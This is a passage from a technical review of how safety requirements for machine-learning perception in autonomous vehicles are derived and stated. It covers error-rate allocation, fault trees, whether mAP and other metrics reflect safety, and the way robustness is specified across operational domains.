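The target is the same in every row, but raising q from 0.90 to 0.95 lowers the permitted error rate by a factor of about 2,000, so engineers would need to measure q precisely before relying on the calculated rate. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reports simulations that support this concern with persistence. When a simulated car followed another vehicle, the longest interval without a detection affected how well it avoided collisions much more than the share of frames with a detection did. A car with a low detection rate could still avoid a collision if the gaps between detections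 were short.

The units also don't match. The perception requirement limits failures per hour, but 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ is the probability of failure in a stretch of 143 frames, and an hour contains about 2,500 such stretches. At that probability, the hourly failure rate would be about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, more than 300 times the limit for the entire perception function. Correcting this would lower the permitted error rate only from 86% to 83% if errors are independent, but would divide it by more than 300 in the last three rows of the table.

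An error rate of 0.027 corresponds to an accuracy of 0.973, but Shahbeigi and colleagues require an accuracy of at least 0.889. They say they balanced the calculated value against "architectural mitigations and offline validation results", but they describe neither. The change raises the permitted error rate from 2.7% to 11.1%. A tracker that bridges short gaps might well justify some relaxation, but the amount is a judgement, and nobody can trace 0.889 back to 10⁻⁸ per hour by calculation.

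### Recall, precision and position

Accuracy can hide an imbalance between frames with and without markings, so the study adds requirements on recall and precision, derived from two limits. False negatives and false positives together may make up at most 2.7% of frames, the stricter value from before the relaxation. Frames in which the model reports no marking, rightly or wrongly, may make up at most 79.8%, because the component must not go 94 consecutive frames without a detection.

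The limit of 0.798 assumes that errors across the 94 frames are independent, since 0.798⁹⁴ is 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. The study therefore treats errors as independent for this limit but correlated for the other. If the reconstructed growth formula also applied to the 94 frames, this limit would be about 0.08.

Shahbeigi and colleagues explore combinations of the four basic counts and obtain from these limits a recall above 0.910 and a precision above 0.995. One combination that fits the limits is 201 correct detections, 20 misses, 1 false detection and 778 correct reports of no marking in every 1,000 frames. But a model with 202 correct detections, 27 misses and no false detections would also satisfy both limits, even though its recall would be only 0.882.

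The combination that fits also implies that only 22% of frames contain a marking, which seems low for a highway. If 80% do, a model with a recall of 0.910 misses 9% of them, or 7.2% of all frames. That is nearly three times the 2.7% limit from which the study derived the recall. To stay within that limit, the model would need a recall of at least 0.966, even if it never reported a false marking. A recall of 0.910 is enough only if markings appear in no more than 30% of frames. That recall does satisfy the relaxed limit of 11.1%, but the study did not derive it from that limit.

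The last requirement is that the mean squared error in the position of correctly detected markings, averaged over the left and right markings in each image, must be less than 0.66 metres. The units are wrong, because a squared error in metres is measured in square metres. If the intended limit is 0.66 square metres, a constant error of 0.81 metres would pass, although the perception requirement allows only 0.66 metres. Using the root mean squared error would correct the units but would still allow large errors in some images as long as others were accurate. A limit on how often, and for how many consecutive frames, the error exceeds 0.66 metres would be much closer to the original requirement.

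The exercise still has value despite these faults, because Shahbeigi and colleagues published intermediate values that let a reader find the weak steps. This was impossible with the stop-sign example. The study covers only one set of driving conditions in detail and extends the requirements to others by dividing the ODD into parts.

### Fault trees and failure probabilities

Engineers often use a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine to cause a hazard, to divide a system's allowance for failure among its components. If any one of several failures is enough, engineers add their probabilities, which is approximately correct when the probabilities are small. They multiply the probabilities when several independent failures must happen together. Engineers can set a target for the hazard and try different values for the components until the hazard's calculated probability meets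 the target.

Before building the tree, Dong and colleagues carry out a hazard study, in which experts consider each flow of data and ask what would happen if a value were wrong, late or missing. For the underwater vehicle, misclassifying an object can cause erratic navigation, which can bring the vehicle too close to the equipment it is inspecting. Some remedies are outside the model, such as keeping the greatest safe distance when the classifier is uncertain. The probability assigned to misclassification becomes the target for the model. The tree for this vehicle has no numerical target at the top, so it illustrates the method but does not produce an error rate.

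One objection to putting an ML model in a fault tree is that aviation practice assigns probabilities to hardware that fails at random, while a trained model that no longer learns always gives the same answer to the same image. Pai replies that the randomness lies in the inputs, so the model's failure probability is the share of inputs it gets wrong, weighted by how often they occur in use. This definition is sound, but it also explains why errors cluster, because inputs that the model gets wrong tend to arrive together.

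### A warning for pilots

Pai applies the method to a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. An earlier analysis had classed the loss of the warning as minor, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour, because pilots are supposed to see the signs themselves. Its fault tree allocated 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to missed signs. There are two signs per flight on average, so the acceptable rate is 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign.

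The aircraft taxies at up to 15.4 m/s, the pilot takes 3 seconds to react, and the brakes slow it by 6 m/s each second. It therefore needs 46 metres for the pilot to react and 20 to brake. The system has to detect the sign from at most 85 metres away, which leaves 19 metres, or about 1.2 seconds. In that time the detector processes 12 images. Simple software confirms the sign if the detector finds it in at least 6 of them, so the system fails if the detector misses it in 7 or more.

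If each image has the same miss probability p and misses are independent, the probability of failure follows the binomial formula:

P(failure) = Σ C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to 12

C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The probability of failure equals the allowed 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124. To leave a margin, Pai requires a miss rate of at most 0.1, or a recall of at least 0.9. At a miss rate of 0.1, the probability of failure is 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the allowance. The earlier analysis used a different formula, which Pai considers weakly justified, and permitted a miss rate of 0.19 with a threshold of 5 detections. For those values, the binomial formula gives a failure probability of 4 × 10⁻⁴, twice the allowance.

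Unlike the stop-sign and lane-centring examples, this derivation shows how recall is calculated from the allocated failure probability. However, one of its additional requirements is odd because it limits misses to 18.7% of the images in a window, or 2 out of 12, although the confirmation software tolerates 6. A detector with a miss rate of exactly 0.1 would exceed this limit in about 11% of windows, even if its errors were independent.

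Pai accepts that the 12 images are not independent, but argues that assuming independence is acceptable for setting requirements, provided that engineers verify the system on realistic, correlated sequences. This defence works only if they test the original requirement, the failure rate per sign. As in the stop-sign example, a detector could reach the required recall of 0.9 and still miss one sign in ten in every image, which is 500 times the failure rate allowed here.

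The calculation also leaves out false warnings. Pai acknowledges that this makes the current requirements too optimistic and plans to extend the method.

### A stopped car

Salay and colleagues' method can derive limits on a detector from a target for crashes, or estimate the crash rate from test results. They demonstrate the second use with a car that approaches a stopped vehicle at 40 km/h, using a detector that processes ten laser scans a second. The tracker drops a vehicle after 9 consecutive misses. They found through physical analysis and simulation that the car would then crash, in the worst case, if it stopped braking for another 0.48 seconds, or 5 scans, so a crash requires at least 14 misses. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) later uses the same figures to study runtime monitoring.

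The longest approach lasts 55 scans, so Salay and colleagues use the binomial formula to calculate the probability of 14 or more misses in 55. In tests, the detector missed the vehicle ahead in 5.2% of ordinary scenes and 4.5% of crowded ones. Allowing for sampling error raises these rates to 6.7% and 11.0%. The allowance is larger for crowded scenes because the test included only 67 of them, compared with 1,479 ordinary ones. Crowded scenes account for almost 90% of the resulting risk, although they are rare and the detector did slightly better in them.

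The final bound is a probability of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per scan, and an hour contains 36,000 scans. At a constant 40 km/h, the bound permits about 0.008 crashes per hour, or one in roughly 125 hours. The true rate should be lower, since Salay and colleagues deliberately assume a stopped car at every junction and a crash after any 14 misses. Even so, the result would not support a claim that the car is as safe as a human driver.

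The assumption about junctions estimates exposure, which is how often a situation occurs in which an error can do harm. *MTBF Model for AVs* treats exposure in more detail, multiplying the rate of severe misses by the probability of driving in each speed range and of meeting a dangerous traffic situation there. For an AV to match human drivers, its rate of severe misses must be below 10⁻⁴. The model assumes that misses are equally likely at every speed, which may not hold in practice because a faster car needs more distance to stop and so must detect objects further away.

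The weakest assumption in the stopped-car calculation is again independence, here between misses in successive scans. Salay and colleagues consider it appropriate for typical cars but not for unusual ones, because a detector that misses an unusual car once will probably miss it in every later scan too. They propose separate formulas for the two groups. If 1 stopped vehicle in 1,000 were of a kind the detector never recognises, the probability of a crash on each approach would be at least 10⁻³. That is ten times the bound calculated for all vehicles together, even though the overall miss rate would rise by only 0.1 percentage points.

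## Do standard performance measures reflect safety?

A threshold on a performance measure is adequate only if every model that reaches it also meets the safety requirements it is meant to ensure. In the stop-sign example, a mean average precision (mAP) of at least 0.90 does not guarantee that a detector meets any of the three requirements: detecting signs in 95% of frames (SR1), reporting non-existent signs in less than 1% of frames (SR2) and placing signs within 1.2 metres of their true position (SR3).

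### What an mAP of 0.90 permits

Suppose that a detector never reports a false sign, but finds nothing at all in one frame in ten, however low the cut-off on its confidence. Its precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.90 and counts as 0 beyond that, so the area under its precision–recall curve is:

mAP = 0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 0 = 0.90

The detector passes, but it misses signs in 10% of frames, twice as many as SR1 permits.

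SR2 can fail in a similar way. Suppose 500 of 1,000 test frames show a sign, and a detector has a precision of 0.95 at every cut-off up to a recall of 0.95. Its mAP is at least 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.9025, which passes. At that recall it finds 475 signs and reports 25 that don't exist, or 2.5 for every 100 frames. The mAP also depends on how many empty frames the test set includes. If testers added 9,000 empty frames and the detector made false reports at the same rate, its precision would fall from 0.95 to about 0.66.

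mAP is a problem for SR3 because it measures position by the overlap of boxes in the image (IoU), not by distance on the road. Suppose a sign 80 metres away is 9.4 pixels wide, and the predicted box is one pixel too wide and one pixel too tall. The IoU is 0.82, well above the usual threshold of 0.5. But a car that judges distance from the size of the box would place the sign about 72 metres away, an error of nearly 8 metres.

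A higher mAP threshold would help with SR1, but it would have to be extreme. Precision never exceeds 1, so the mAP never exceeds the highest recall that the detector reaches. An mAP of 0.95 therefore guarantees that some cut-off gives a recall of 0.95, though possibly with very low precision. To guarantee a precision of 0.90 at that recall, engineers would need an mAP of 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.995. That threshold would exclude adequate detectors, such as one with a precision of 0.93 up to a recall of 0.95 and no correct detections beyond that. Its mAP is only 0.88, yet it meets SR1 and, if signs appear in 5% of frames, makes false reports in only about 0.4% of all frames.

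mAP summarises a detector's performance across all its cut-offs, but the car uses only one. A detector with an mAP of 0.995 might have a recall of only 0.80 in use if engineers set the cut-off too high. Testers can avoid this problem by measuring recall and false reports at the cut-off the car will use.

### Equal scores, unequal consequences

Even at the right cut-off, recall is an average over errors that may differ greatly in their effects. So is accuracy, as the misread speed limits showed. A car that mistakes a 30 mph sign for a 60 mph one, an error Paterson and colleagues mention, may need about four times the braking distance. The opposite error can also cause a collision if the car slows suddenly on a fast road, so each direction of error needs its own limit. The danger also depends on the surroundings. Shahbeigi and Hawkins point out that missing a speed-limit sign is less dangerous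 on an empty highway than on a busy one.

The same problem arises with pedestrians. Suppose that a test set contains 1,000 pedestrians, 30 of them in the car's path, and that two detectors each miss 20 people. Both have a recall of 0.98. But if the first misses only people on the pavement and the second misses only people in the car's path, their recall for people in the path is 1.00 and 0.33 respectively. Engineers could set a separate, stricter requirement for that group, but they couldn't ignore the others, since someone on the pavement may step into the road.

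Better detection can lead to worse driving decisions. Cong and Luong (2026), in *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, ran the same detector on low-resolution and high-resolution images and passed its output to a simple braking controller. In one frame, the high-resolution version found a bus that the low-resolution version had missed, and the car correctly slowed. In another, it again found a bus that the low-resolution version had missed, but the position estimate wrongly put the bus in the car's path, so the car braked hard unnecessarily.

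The researchers scored each decision with a penalty for braking too little, braking needlessly or changing command. Across 34,149 frames, the higher resolution changed the penalty in 2,893 and made it worse in 46.9% of those. For comparison, swapping detectors with nearly equal recall made the penalty worse in 45.5% of the affected frames for one pair and 52.4% for another. The detectors were off-the-shelf models with no extra training on driving images, so the percentages may not apply to a production system.

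### Weighting errors by severity

One remedy is to give nearby objects more weight. With inverse-distance weighting, a pedestrian at 10 metres counts five times as much as one at 50 metres. *Revisiting 3D Object Detection From an Egocentric Perspective* (2021) proposes a related measure that counts a detection as correct if the error in its estimated distance is within a set limit. This measure is closer to SR3 than box overlap is.

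Unlike distance alone, time to collision (TTC) accounts for speed, because it is the gap R divided by the closing speed Δv. A car 50 metres away closing at 25 m/s has a TTC of 2 seconds, while one 20 metres away closing at 2 m/s has a TTC of 10 seconds. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) takes a similar approach. It uses a published set of rules for safe distances to mark out zones where a collision is possible, and lowers the score for undetected objects in those zones and for late detections.

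Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, object that TTC does not distinguish between a missed object, which may cause a crash, and a phantom, which causes needless braking. They calculate the braking that each error would demand. If both speeds are constant and the car takes t seconds to react, the deceleration needed is:

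a = Δv² / (2(R − Δv × t))

With the paper's reaction time of 0.3 seconds and a closing speed of 10 m/s, a missed object requires a braking deceleration, *a*, of 1.1 m/s² if it is 50 metres ahead and 7.1 m/s² if it is 10 metres ahead. The score for a missed object is the highest *a* while it remains undetected. The score for a phantom is its average *a* multiplied by its duration, which is meant to represent the speed lost. In one recording, a phantom lasted 19 seconds and never required more than 1.6 m/s², but its score was 7.2 m/s, or 26 km/h.

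On two public driving datasets, 65% to 93% of errors fell below the severity thresholds that Kaul and colleagues chose. Setting those errors aside would leave engineers far fewer to examine, but the method has two weaknesses. First, it averages the braking a phantom requires over only the frames that require braking, then multiplies that average by the phantom's whole duration. A phantom that lasts 10 seconds and requires braking at 1 m/s² for just one of them would slow the car by 1 m/s, but its score would be 10 m/s.

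The other weakness is that the initial check for possible collisions ignores lanes. It surrounds each vehicle with a zone that grows to 26 metres on either side after five seconds, so a parked car that the vehicle would safely pass can count as a danger. Kaul and colleagues recommend their scores for finding and ranking failures, not as a substitute for testing the whole system.

### Comparing the vehicle's plans

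An alternative is to run a planner twice, once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, and compare the results. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, trained a neural planner on 1.2 million recorded trajectories to predict where a car will be over the next 4 seconds or so. At each future time, the planner gives every position x a probability, P(x) with the true objects and Q(x) with the detected ones. The difference between the two is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

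D = Σ P(x) ln(P(x) / Q(x))

Adding the values for all the future times gives the measure, called planning KL-divergence (PKL). A perfect detector scores 0.

Suppose the planner gives a probability of 0.9 to stopping and 0.1 to driving on when there is a pedestrian on the crossing, and that missing the pedestrian reverses these values. Then D = 0.9 × ln 9 + 0.1 × ln(1/9) = 1.76. If missing the pedestrian does not change the plan, D = 0. But a falsely detected pedestrian that makes the car stop on an empty road also gives D = 1.76, because PKL measures how much the plan changes, not how dangerous the change is.

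Philion and colleagues removed five vehicles from each scene. PKL penalised the loss of near and fast vehicles more heavily than the loss of distant or slow ones. The nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), which combines mAP with errors in properties such as position, size and heading, was almost the same whichever vehicles were removed. Philion and colleagues also showed people pairs of detector outputs that PKL and NDS ranked differently, and asked which output was more dangerous. In 79% of 730 responses, people chose the one that PKL ranked as more dangerous. However, comments suggested that some participants had misunderstood the task, and opinions about danger are weaker evidence than collisions.

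*Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) describes a method that could separate dangerous changes from harmless ones. It represents the planner as maximising expected utility, which includes safety, traffic rules, smoothness and progress, and analyses how perception errors affect that utility. How well the result reflects safety depends on the weight safety is given in the utility.

Antonante, Veer and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles*, compare risks while the car is driving. Their monitor needs another program to notice a failure, such as an obstacle that the radar sees and the camera misses, and to construct a plausible corrected scene. It then predicts many possible futures for both scenes and gives each a cost, based for instance on TTC. If A is the cost in the scene as perceived and B the cost in the corrected scene,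 the relative risk is:

Pr(B > θ | A ≤ θ)

In the best-performing version, θ is the 99th percentile of the costs in the perceived scene. The relative risk rises sharply when the system fails to detect a car in the vehicle's path, but changes little if the vehicle won't meet the undetected car.

Antonante and colleagues tested the monitor on 100 simulated failures, 24 of which led to a collision. It warned of 22 of the collisions, on average 4.7 seconds ahead, and raised 5 false alarms. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.86, compared with 0.43 and 0.39 for the two existing methods. They chose the 99% setting using the same 100 scenarios, but even their worst setting scored 0.70. A larger limitation is that the test assumed the car had already recognised the failure, because they produced the corrected scenes by adding small errors to the true ones.

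### Allowing for weak evidence

All these measures depend on the test data. According to Shahbeigi and Hawkins, Herd and Burton (2024) propose making performance measures more conservative by accounting for sample size, calibration and dataset coverage. If a detector is well calibrated, 80% of the boxes it gives a confidence of 0.8, for example, are correct. Coverage matters because recall measured in daylight is poor evidence of recall at night.

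Herd and Burton use subjective logic, which divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, adding up to 1. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) gives an example for a detector that found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a recall of 95.66%. With n = 2,440 cones, the calculation is:

- belief = 2,334 / (n + 2) = 0.9558
- disbelief = 106 / (n + 2) = 0.0434
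- uncertainty = 2 / (n + 2) = 0.0008

A detector that found 22 of 23 cones would have almost the same recall, but the belief would be only 0.88 and the uncertainty 0.08.

The usual 95% confidence interval for this recall runs from about 94.8% to 96.4%, so the uncertainty of 0.0008 is not a margin of error. The test doesn't establish a recall of 95%, even though the belief exceeds 0.95. The example adds more uncertainty for doubts about the dataset, and how much to add is a judgement. If a fifth of the operating conditions were missing from the test data, an engineer might multiply belief and disbelief by 0.8, which would lower belief to 0.76 and raise uncertainty to 0.20. This corrects for weak evidence but not for the choice of measure, because a lowered recall still gives the same weight to a pedestrian in the car's path as to one on the pavement.

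### Evidence from simulated driving

In a closed-loop simulation, the car's actions change what its sensors detect next, so testers can observe whether errors lead to collisions. In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) tested 16 laser-based detectors in the same simulated car, driving 36 urban routes of about 1.5 kilometres with each. They compared each detector's test scores with the number of collisions and with a driving score based on progress and infractions. The table gives the strength of each correlation, where 1 is the highest possible value.

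| Measure | Correlation with driving score | Correlation with collisions |
|---|---|---|
| NDS | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Average precision | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Average precision adjusted for heading | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Average distance between planned paths | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Distance between the ends of planned paths | 0.70 | 0.65 |

Average precision did well, while the two plan-based measures were the weakest predictors of collisions. Weighting average precision by inverse distance raised its correlation with collisions to 0.96 but lowered its correlation with the driving score, because the weighting favours cautious cars that make less progress.

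The ranking is uncertain. Even if the 16 detectors were independent, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.81 would run from about 0.5 to 0.93. They were not independent, because they were eight designs at two stages of training. All of them used the same planner, and Schreier and colleagues did not test PKL itself. A strong correlation also does not justify a threshold. If detectors with a higher mAP have fewer collisions, engineers can use mAP to choose between them, but the best one may still have too many.

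Newer studies have mixed results. Cong and Luong tested whether the effect of better detection on a single decision predicted its effect over the next 8 seconds of simulated driving. The two effects had the same direction in 57% of 70 cases (95% interval 41% to 73%), which is compatible with chance. Even a measure based on the car's decisions may therefore fail to predict what happens next.

*Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) reports more encouraging results for a system that probes the planner with hypothetical objects to guide its perception. In 465 simulated drives, it caused the fewest needless hard-braking episodes and missed the fewest occasions when the car had to brake. It had 2 preventable collisions, compared with 5 to 8 for the alternatives, but these numbers are too small to rank the systems firmly. The paper limits its conclusions to braking behaviour.

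Studies of complete driving models show that a measure's name does not indicate how well it predicts driving quality. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared eight models on recorded data and in simulation. A composite score that included safety had a correlation of 0.90 with simulated driving quality, but the correlation for its collision component alone was only 0.45, partly because most models scored near the maximum on it. *iPad* (2025) compared 20 versions of a driving model at different stages of training and found a negative correlation between collision measures on recorded data and driving quality, possibly because the other vehicles in the recorded-data test did not react to the car. Neither study tested object detectors.

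### The case for standard measures

Standard measures are quick to calculate and widely understood. Schreier and colleagues needed about four minutes to calculate the scores for a detector, but three days to test it in simulation. Researchers who use the same dataset and settings can also compare their results directly. According to *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a survey of research on how simulated and real tests differ, 27 studies used average precision and only 3 used safety distances or near misses.

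Standard measures also don't depend on a particular planner. *Revisiting 3D Object Detection From an Egocentric Perspective* objects that a planner trained on perfect object positions may not behave like a real one, which engineers usually tune to a particular perception system. A poor planner-based score is also harder to interpret, because the fault may lie in the planner. Cong and Luong's results support this concern. With one published planner, better detection changed the safety score in 45 of 1,440 situations, but with another it did so in only 5. In a separate comparison of two driving systems, the same change affected both in 79 frames, and in 40 of these it helped one and harmed the other.

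However, it is appropriate for a safety requirement to depend partly on the planner, because an error that one car can tolerate may cause another to crash. Developers can reasonably use mAP to compare detectors and track progress. But to accept a detector for use in a car, they need to limit the errors that affect that car's safety and use a simulation with its actual planner to check that the detector stays within those limits. They would have to repeat the simulation whenever the planner changed, even if the detector stayed the same.

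## How are robustness requirements stated?

A robustness requirement specifies the conditions in which a model must keep meeting its performance requirements. Shahbeigi and Hawkins find no agreed formal definition of robustness, partly because the concern differs between applications. Vision researchers study noisy images, for example, while language researchers study typing errors and slang. In work on camera-based systems, robustness can concern small changes in an image, variation across the operating domain, or inputs from outside that domain.

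### Small changes, wide variation and unfamiliar inputs

In its narrowest sense, robustness means that a tiny change to an input does not change the output. Researchers usually limit how much each pixel can change, for example to 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is about half of one brightness step in an ordinary digital image, which is too small to see. Much of this research concerns attackers who calculate the change most likely to fool a model. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) describe this as worst-case performance in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*. They instead study average performance over a realistic range of changes, because real-world changes are often much larger.

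Fog, for example, visibly alters almost every pixel, so for a car it is more useful to define robustness as steady performance across the operational design domain (ODD). AMLAS comes close to this definition, but Paterson and colleagues define robustness relative to the training data. Under their definition, adding foggy images to the training set would make fog an ordinary condition, even though the car would encounter just as much of it. A definition based on the ODD does not depend on which images developers collect.

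The only requirement for inputs from outside the ODD is to recognise them, so that the fallback can start. According to *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), the limits of a system's ODD do not always match the limits of the data relevant to the model. A British road in daylight is inside Ego's ODD, yet low sun on a wet surface may produce an image unlike any in the training set. Checking the weather and the location would not reveal this, so engineers also need a check on the images.

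### The six features of MLR2

In the stop-sign example, MLR2 requires the detector to reach MLR1's mAP of 0.90 across six features of the operating domain. AMLAS calls such features dimensions of variation. They can describe the environment, sensor noise or differences between the people involved, and domain experts set the range for each.

| Feature | Levels |
|---|---|
| Rain | None, low, medium, high |
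| Fog | None, low, medium, high |
| Glare angle | None, 0, 30, 60 |
| Ambient light | Normal, bright, dark |
| Obscuration | None, 10%, 50% |
| Damage | None, minor, severe |

Most of these levels are described in words, which testers cannot apply consistently without measurements. "High" fog might mean a visibility of 200 metres or of 50. SR1 covers signs up to 80 metres away, so a camera could hardly meet it at a visibility of 50 metres. Testers could check a limit such as "visibility of at least 150 metres" by measuring the fog when they collect the images. The percentages are clearer but do not cover every case. A sign that is 30% covered presumably counts, but it is unclear whether one that is 60% covered does.

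The pedestrian example contains similar phrases. The requirement to perform "in the defined range of lighting" leaves the range undefined. Until engineers write down the lowest and highest light levels in lux, two testers could choose very different images and both claim to have checked the requirement. "Irrespective of pose" sets no limits, so no number of successful tests could confirm that the component meets it, though one missed person lying on the crossing would show that it doesn't. Engineers could make it testable by listing the postures that matter, dividing the angle at which a person faces the camera into sectors, and setting a minimum recall for each combination of posture and sector.

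Paterson and colleagues also expect a justification that the features are sufficient. Their illustrative list omits camera faults, such as a dirty or scratched lens.

### Every condition or the average

Testers could check MLR2 with a single score for all the images, by varying one feature at a time (16 conditions), or by testing all 1,728 combinations. Paterson and colleagues describe checking MLR1 as "each of the features" varies, which suggests the one-at-a-time approach. But they also add verification images that combine fog, low light and partly hidden signs, because human drivers or earlier systems are known to fail on certain combinations.

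The choice can decide whether a detector passes. Suppose a detector has an mAP of 0.92 in clear weather and 0.30 in thick fog, and 3% of the images show thick fog. The weighted average is 0.97 × 0.92 + 0.03 × 0.30 = 0.90, so the detector passes although it is nearly useless in thick fog. An mAP calculated from the pooled images would differ slightly from this average, but it could also hide the failure.

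Pai removes the ambiguity for the airport warning system by stating that the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ applies to the *average* probability of missing a sign. An average suits a target for total harm if each condition is weighted by how often it occurs. But suppose 1% of signs appear in fog and the system misses 1 in 100 of those. Misses in fog then add only 1 × 10⁻⁴ to the average, half the limit, although the miss rate in fog is 50 times the limit. The pilots, who are meant to be the backup, may not see the sign in fog either.

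Requiring the car to meet the threshold in every combination of conditions would be too strict, because even a careful driver might miss a badly damaged, half-covered sign in darkness, heavy rain and thick fog. A workable requirement would limit the average risk, set a minimum performance for each important condition, and list the combinations in which the car must not drive itself.

### Partial operational domains

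In the lane-centring study, Shahbeigi and colleagues do not follow AMLAS in writing separate robustness requirements. They attach their performance requirements to named subsets of the ODD, called partial operational domains (PODs). Each entry in the specification has this form:

(requirements R, {POD₁, POD₂, …})

Together, the PODs must cover every part of the ODD that is relevant to the model. Engineers begin with one subset, POD₀, and create others by changing its attributes. In the published illustration, POD₀ has sunny weather and POD₁ has rain. Experts decide which attributes matter. Road surface affects lane detection, for example, but air temperature may not. They record the attributes they leave out so that someone can later compare the PODs with the full ODD. If another attribute turns out to affect the model, they extend both the PODs and the requirements.

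The requirement applies to each POD separately, so a model that fails in rain fails the requirement even if it does well in sunshine. But the score within a POD is still an average, so if one POD included every kind of rain, a model could meet the requirement and still fail in the heaviest rain.

Using the same threshold in every POD may also be wrong. A car needs more distance to stop on a wet road, so it may have to detect lanes or signs from further away when it rains. The notation allows different requirements for different PODs, but the study derives thresholds only for POD₀.

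Merging PODs can also hide untested combinations of attributes. The study represents each POD as a tree of attributes and merges the trees to check coverage. Suppose engineers test sun on a good surface, rain on a good surface and sun on a worn surface. The merged tree contains both kinds of weather and both kinds of surface, so it looks complete, but nobody has tested rain on a worn surface. To detect this gap, the coverage check would have to compare combinations of attributes as well as individual attributes. Shahbeigi and colleagues leave the method for specifying PODs to future work.

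### Situation coverage for camera faults

*Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) proposes one way to choose the subsets. The proposal concerns the ways a car's camera can deteriorate and has three stages.

In the first stage, engineers list the noise factors. The proposal starts from a published list of 30, in five groups: differences in manufacture, changes over time, use, the environment, and interactions with the rest of the vehicle. It keeps factors that alter the brightness or position of pixels and excludes those that only slow the camera or cause lost frames. This makes sense for a model that processes one image at a time, but for a tracker, a lost frame has much the same effect as a missed detection, so another requirement has to limit lost frames.

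The published table contains 22 factors, each with two or three states. In the second stage, engineers combine the states within each group and remove combinations that cannot occur. The five resulting grids contain 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 situations, or 252 in total. Four of the grids keep every possible combination. In the group for use, the rules reduced 144 combinations to 108. Excluding vehicle impacts that leave the camera in place would account for this reduction. The table lists two more dependencies in that group, and applying all three strictly would leave 70 combinations. But scratches and obstructions only "often" occur together, so strict rules would remove situations that can happen.

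Keeping the groups separate also leaves out dangerous combinations. Low light belongs to one group and a scratched lens to another, so no situation contains both. Combining all five grids would produce about 81 million situations, and Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues plan to develop ways to select the most critical ones.

In the third stage, each row of a grid becomes a POD attached to a performance requirement. In the paper's example, the requirement to identify pedestrians from 50 metres away now applies "under all conditions" in the listed PODs. The last row of the grid for use describes a misplaced camera that has been struck, with contaminants, heavy obstruction and deep scratches on the lens. No detector could be expected to work in that state, so engineers must also decide which rows should make the car stop instead.

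The suggested states make that decision harder. A "low" level of scratching is one the model can tolerate, and a "high" level is one that impairs object detection. A requirement to detect pedestrians through a highly scratched lens would then contradict itself, and a better model would change the meaning of "high". Measuring scratching by the area of the lens it covers would avoid both problems.

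The proposal is a position paper with no experiment and only illustrative expert input. Earlier evidence is also limited, as *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (2019) found that researchers had used situation coverage to build manageable test sets but had hardly evaluated how well those sets exposed faults.

### Limits set by human perception

The limits of a range can also come from experiments on people. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, argue that a change to an image should not affect a model if it does not affect a person's decision. To apply this, they need a measure of how much an image has changed visually. The setting of an image filter won't do, because the same increase in brightness makes a dark image clearer and a bright one harder to see. They use an established estimate of how much visual information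 survives, called visual information fidelity (VIF), and define the visual change as:

Δ = 1 − VIF

A value of 0 means no visible loss, and 1 means no information is left. Changes that improve the image, or that people cannot see, also count as 0.

About 2,000 people viewed images for 200 milliseconds each and chose whether each image showed a car. Hu and colleagues tested eight kinds of change to the images, selected using a checklist of hazards for computer vision, and collected 80,000 answers. For each kind, they estimated the value of Δ at which people became significantly less accurate than on the original images, and the value at which people stopped giving consistent answers to the original and altered versions. The table shows some of the results.

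| Change to the image | Limit for staying correct | Limit for giving the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The resulting requirement for frost is that a model must be at least as accurate on images with Δ up to 0.84 as on the originals. The limits apply only to images similar to those tested. On a second set, with much lower resolution, the limit for frost was 0.61. The limits also depend on the size of the experiment, because with more participants a smaller drop in accuracy becomes statistically significant.

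None of the 13 models tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, but the test was extremely strict. With added noise, the accuracy of one widely used model, ResNet50, fell by 0.0045, with a standard deviation of 0.0061. To pass with that much sampling error, a model would have to be about 0.01 more accurate on the noisy images than on the originals. ResNet50's accuracy on the originals was already 0.995, so it could not have gained that much. A requirement that allowed a small, stated loss of accuracy would better separate good models from bad ones.

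Preserving accuracy is not enough by itself. Hu and colleagues explain the requirement with an example in which a model passes by classifying one-third of the images correctly both before and after a change in brightness. Engineers therefore still need a performance threshold such as MLR1.

A stronger objection is that people and models fail differently. Shen and colleagues repeated the comparison with 7,718 people and 14 kinds of change. No model matched people over the whole range, although a few did slightly better than people at particular levels. Some changes, such as different types of noise, affected people similarly but models differently. A model that performs well with one kind of noise may therefore fail with another that looks equally harmless to an engineer, so each kind needs its own test.

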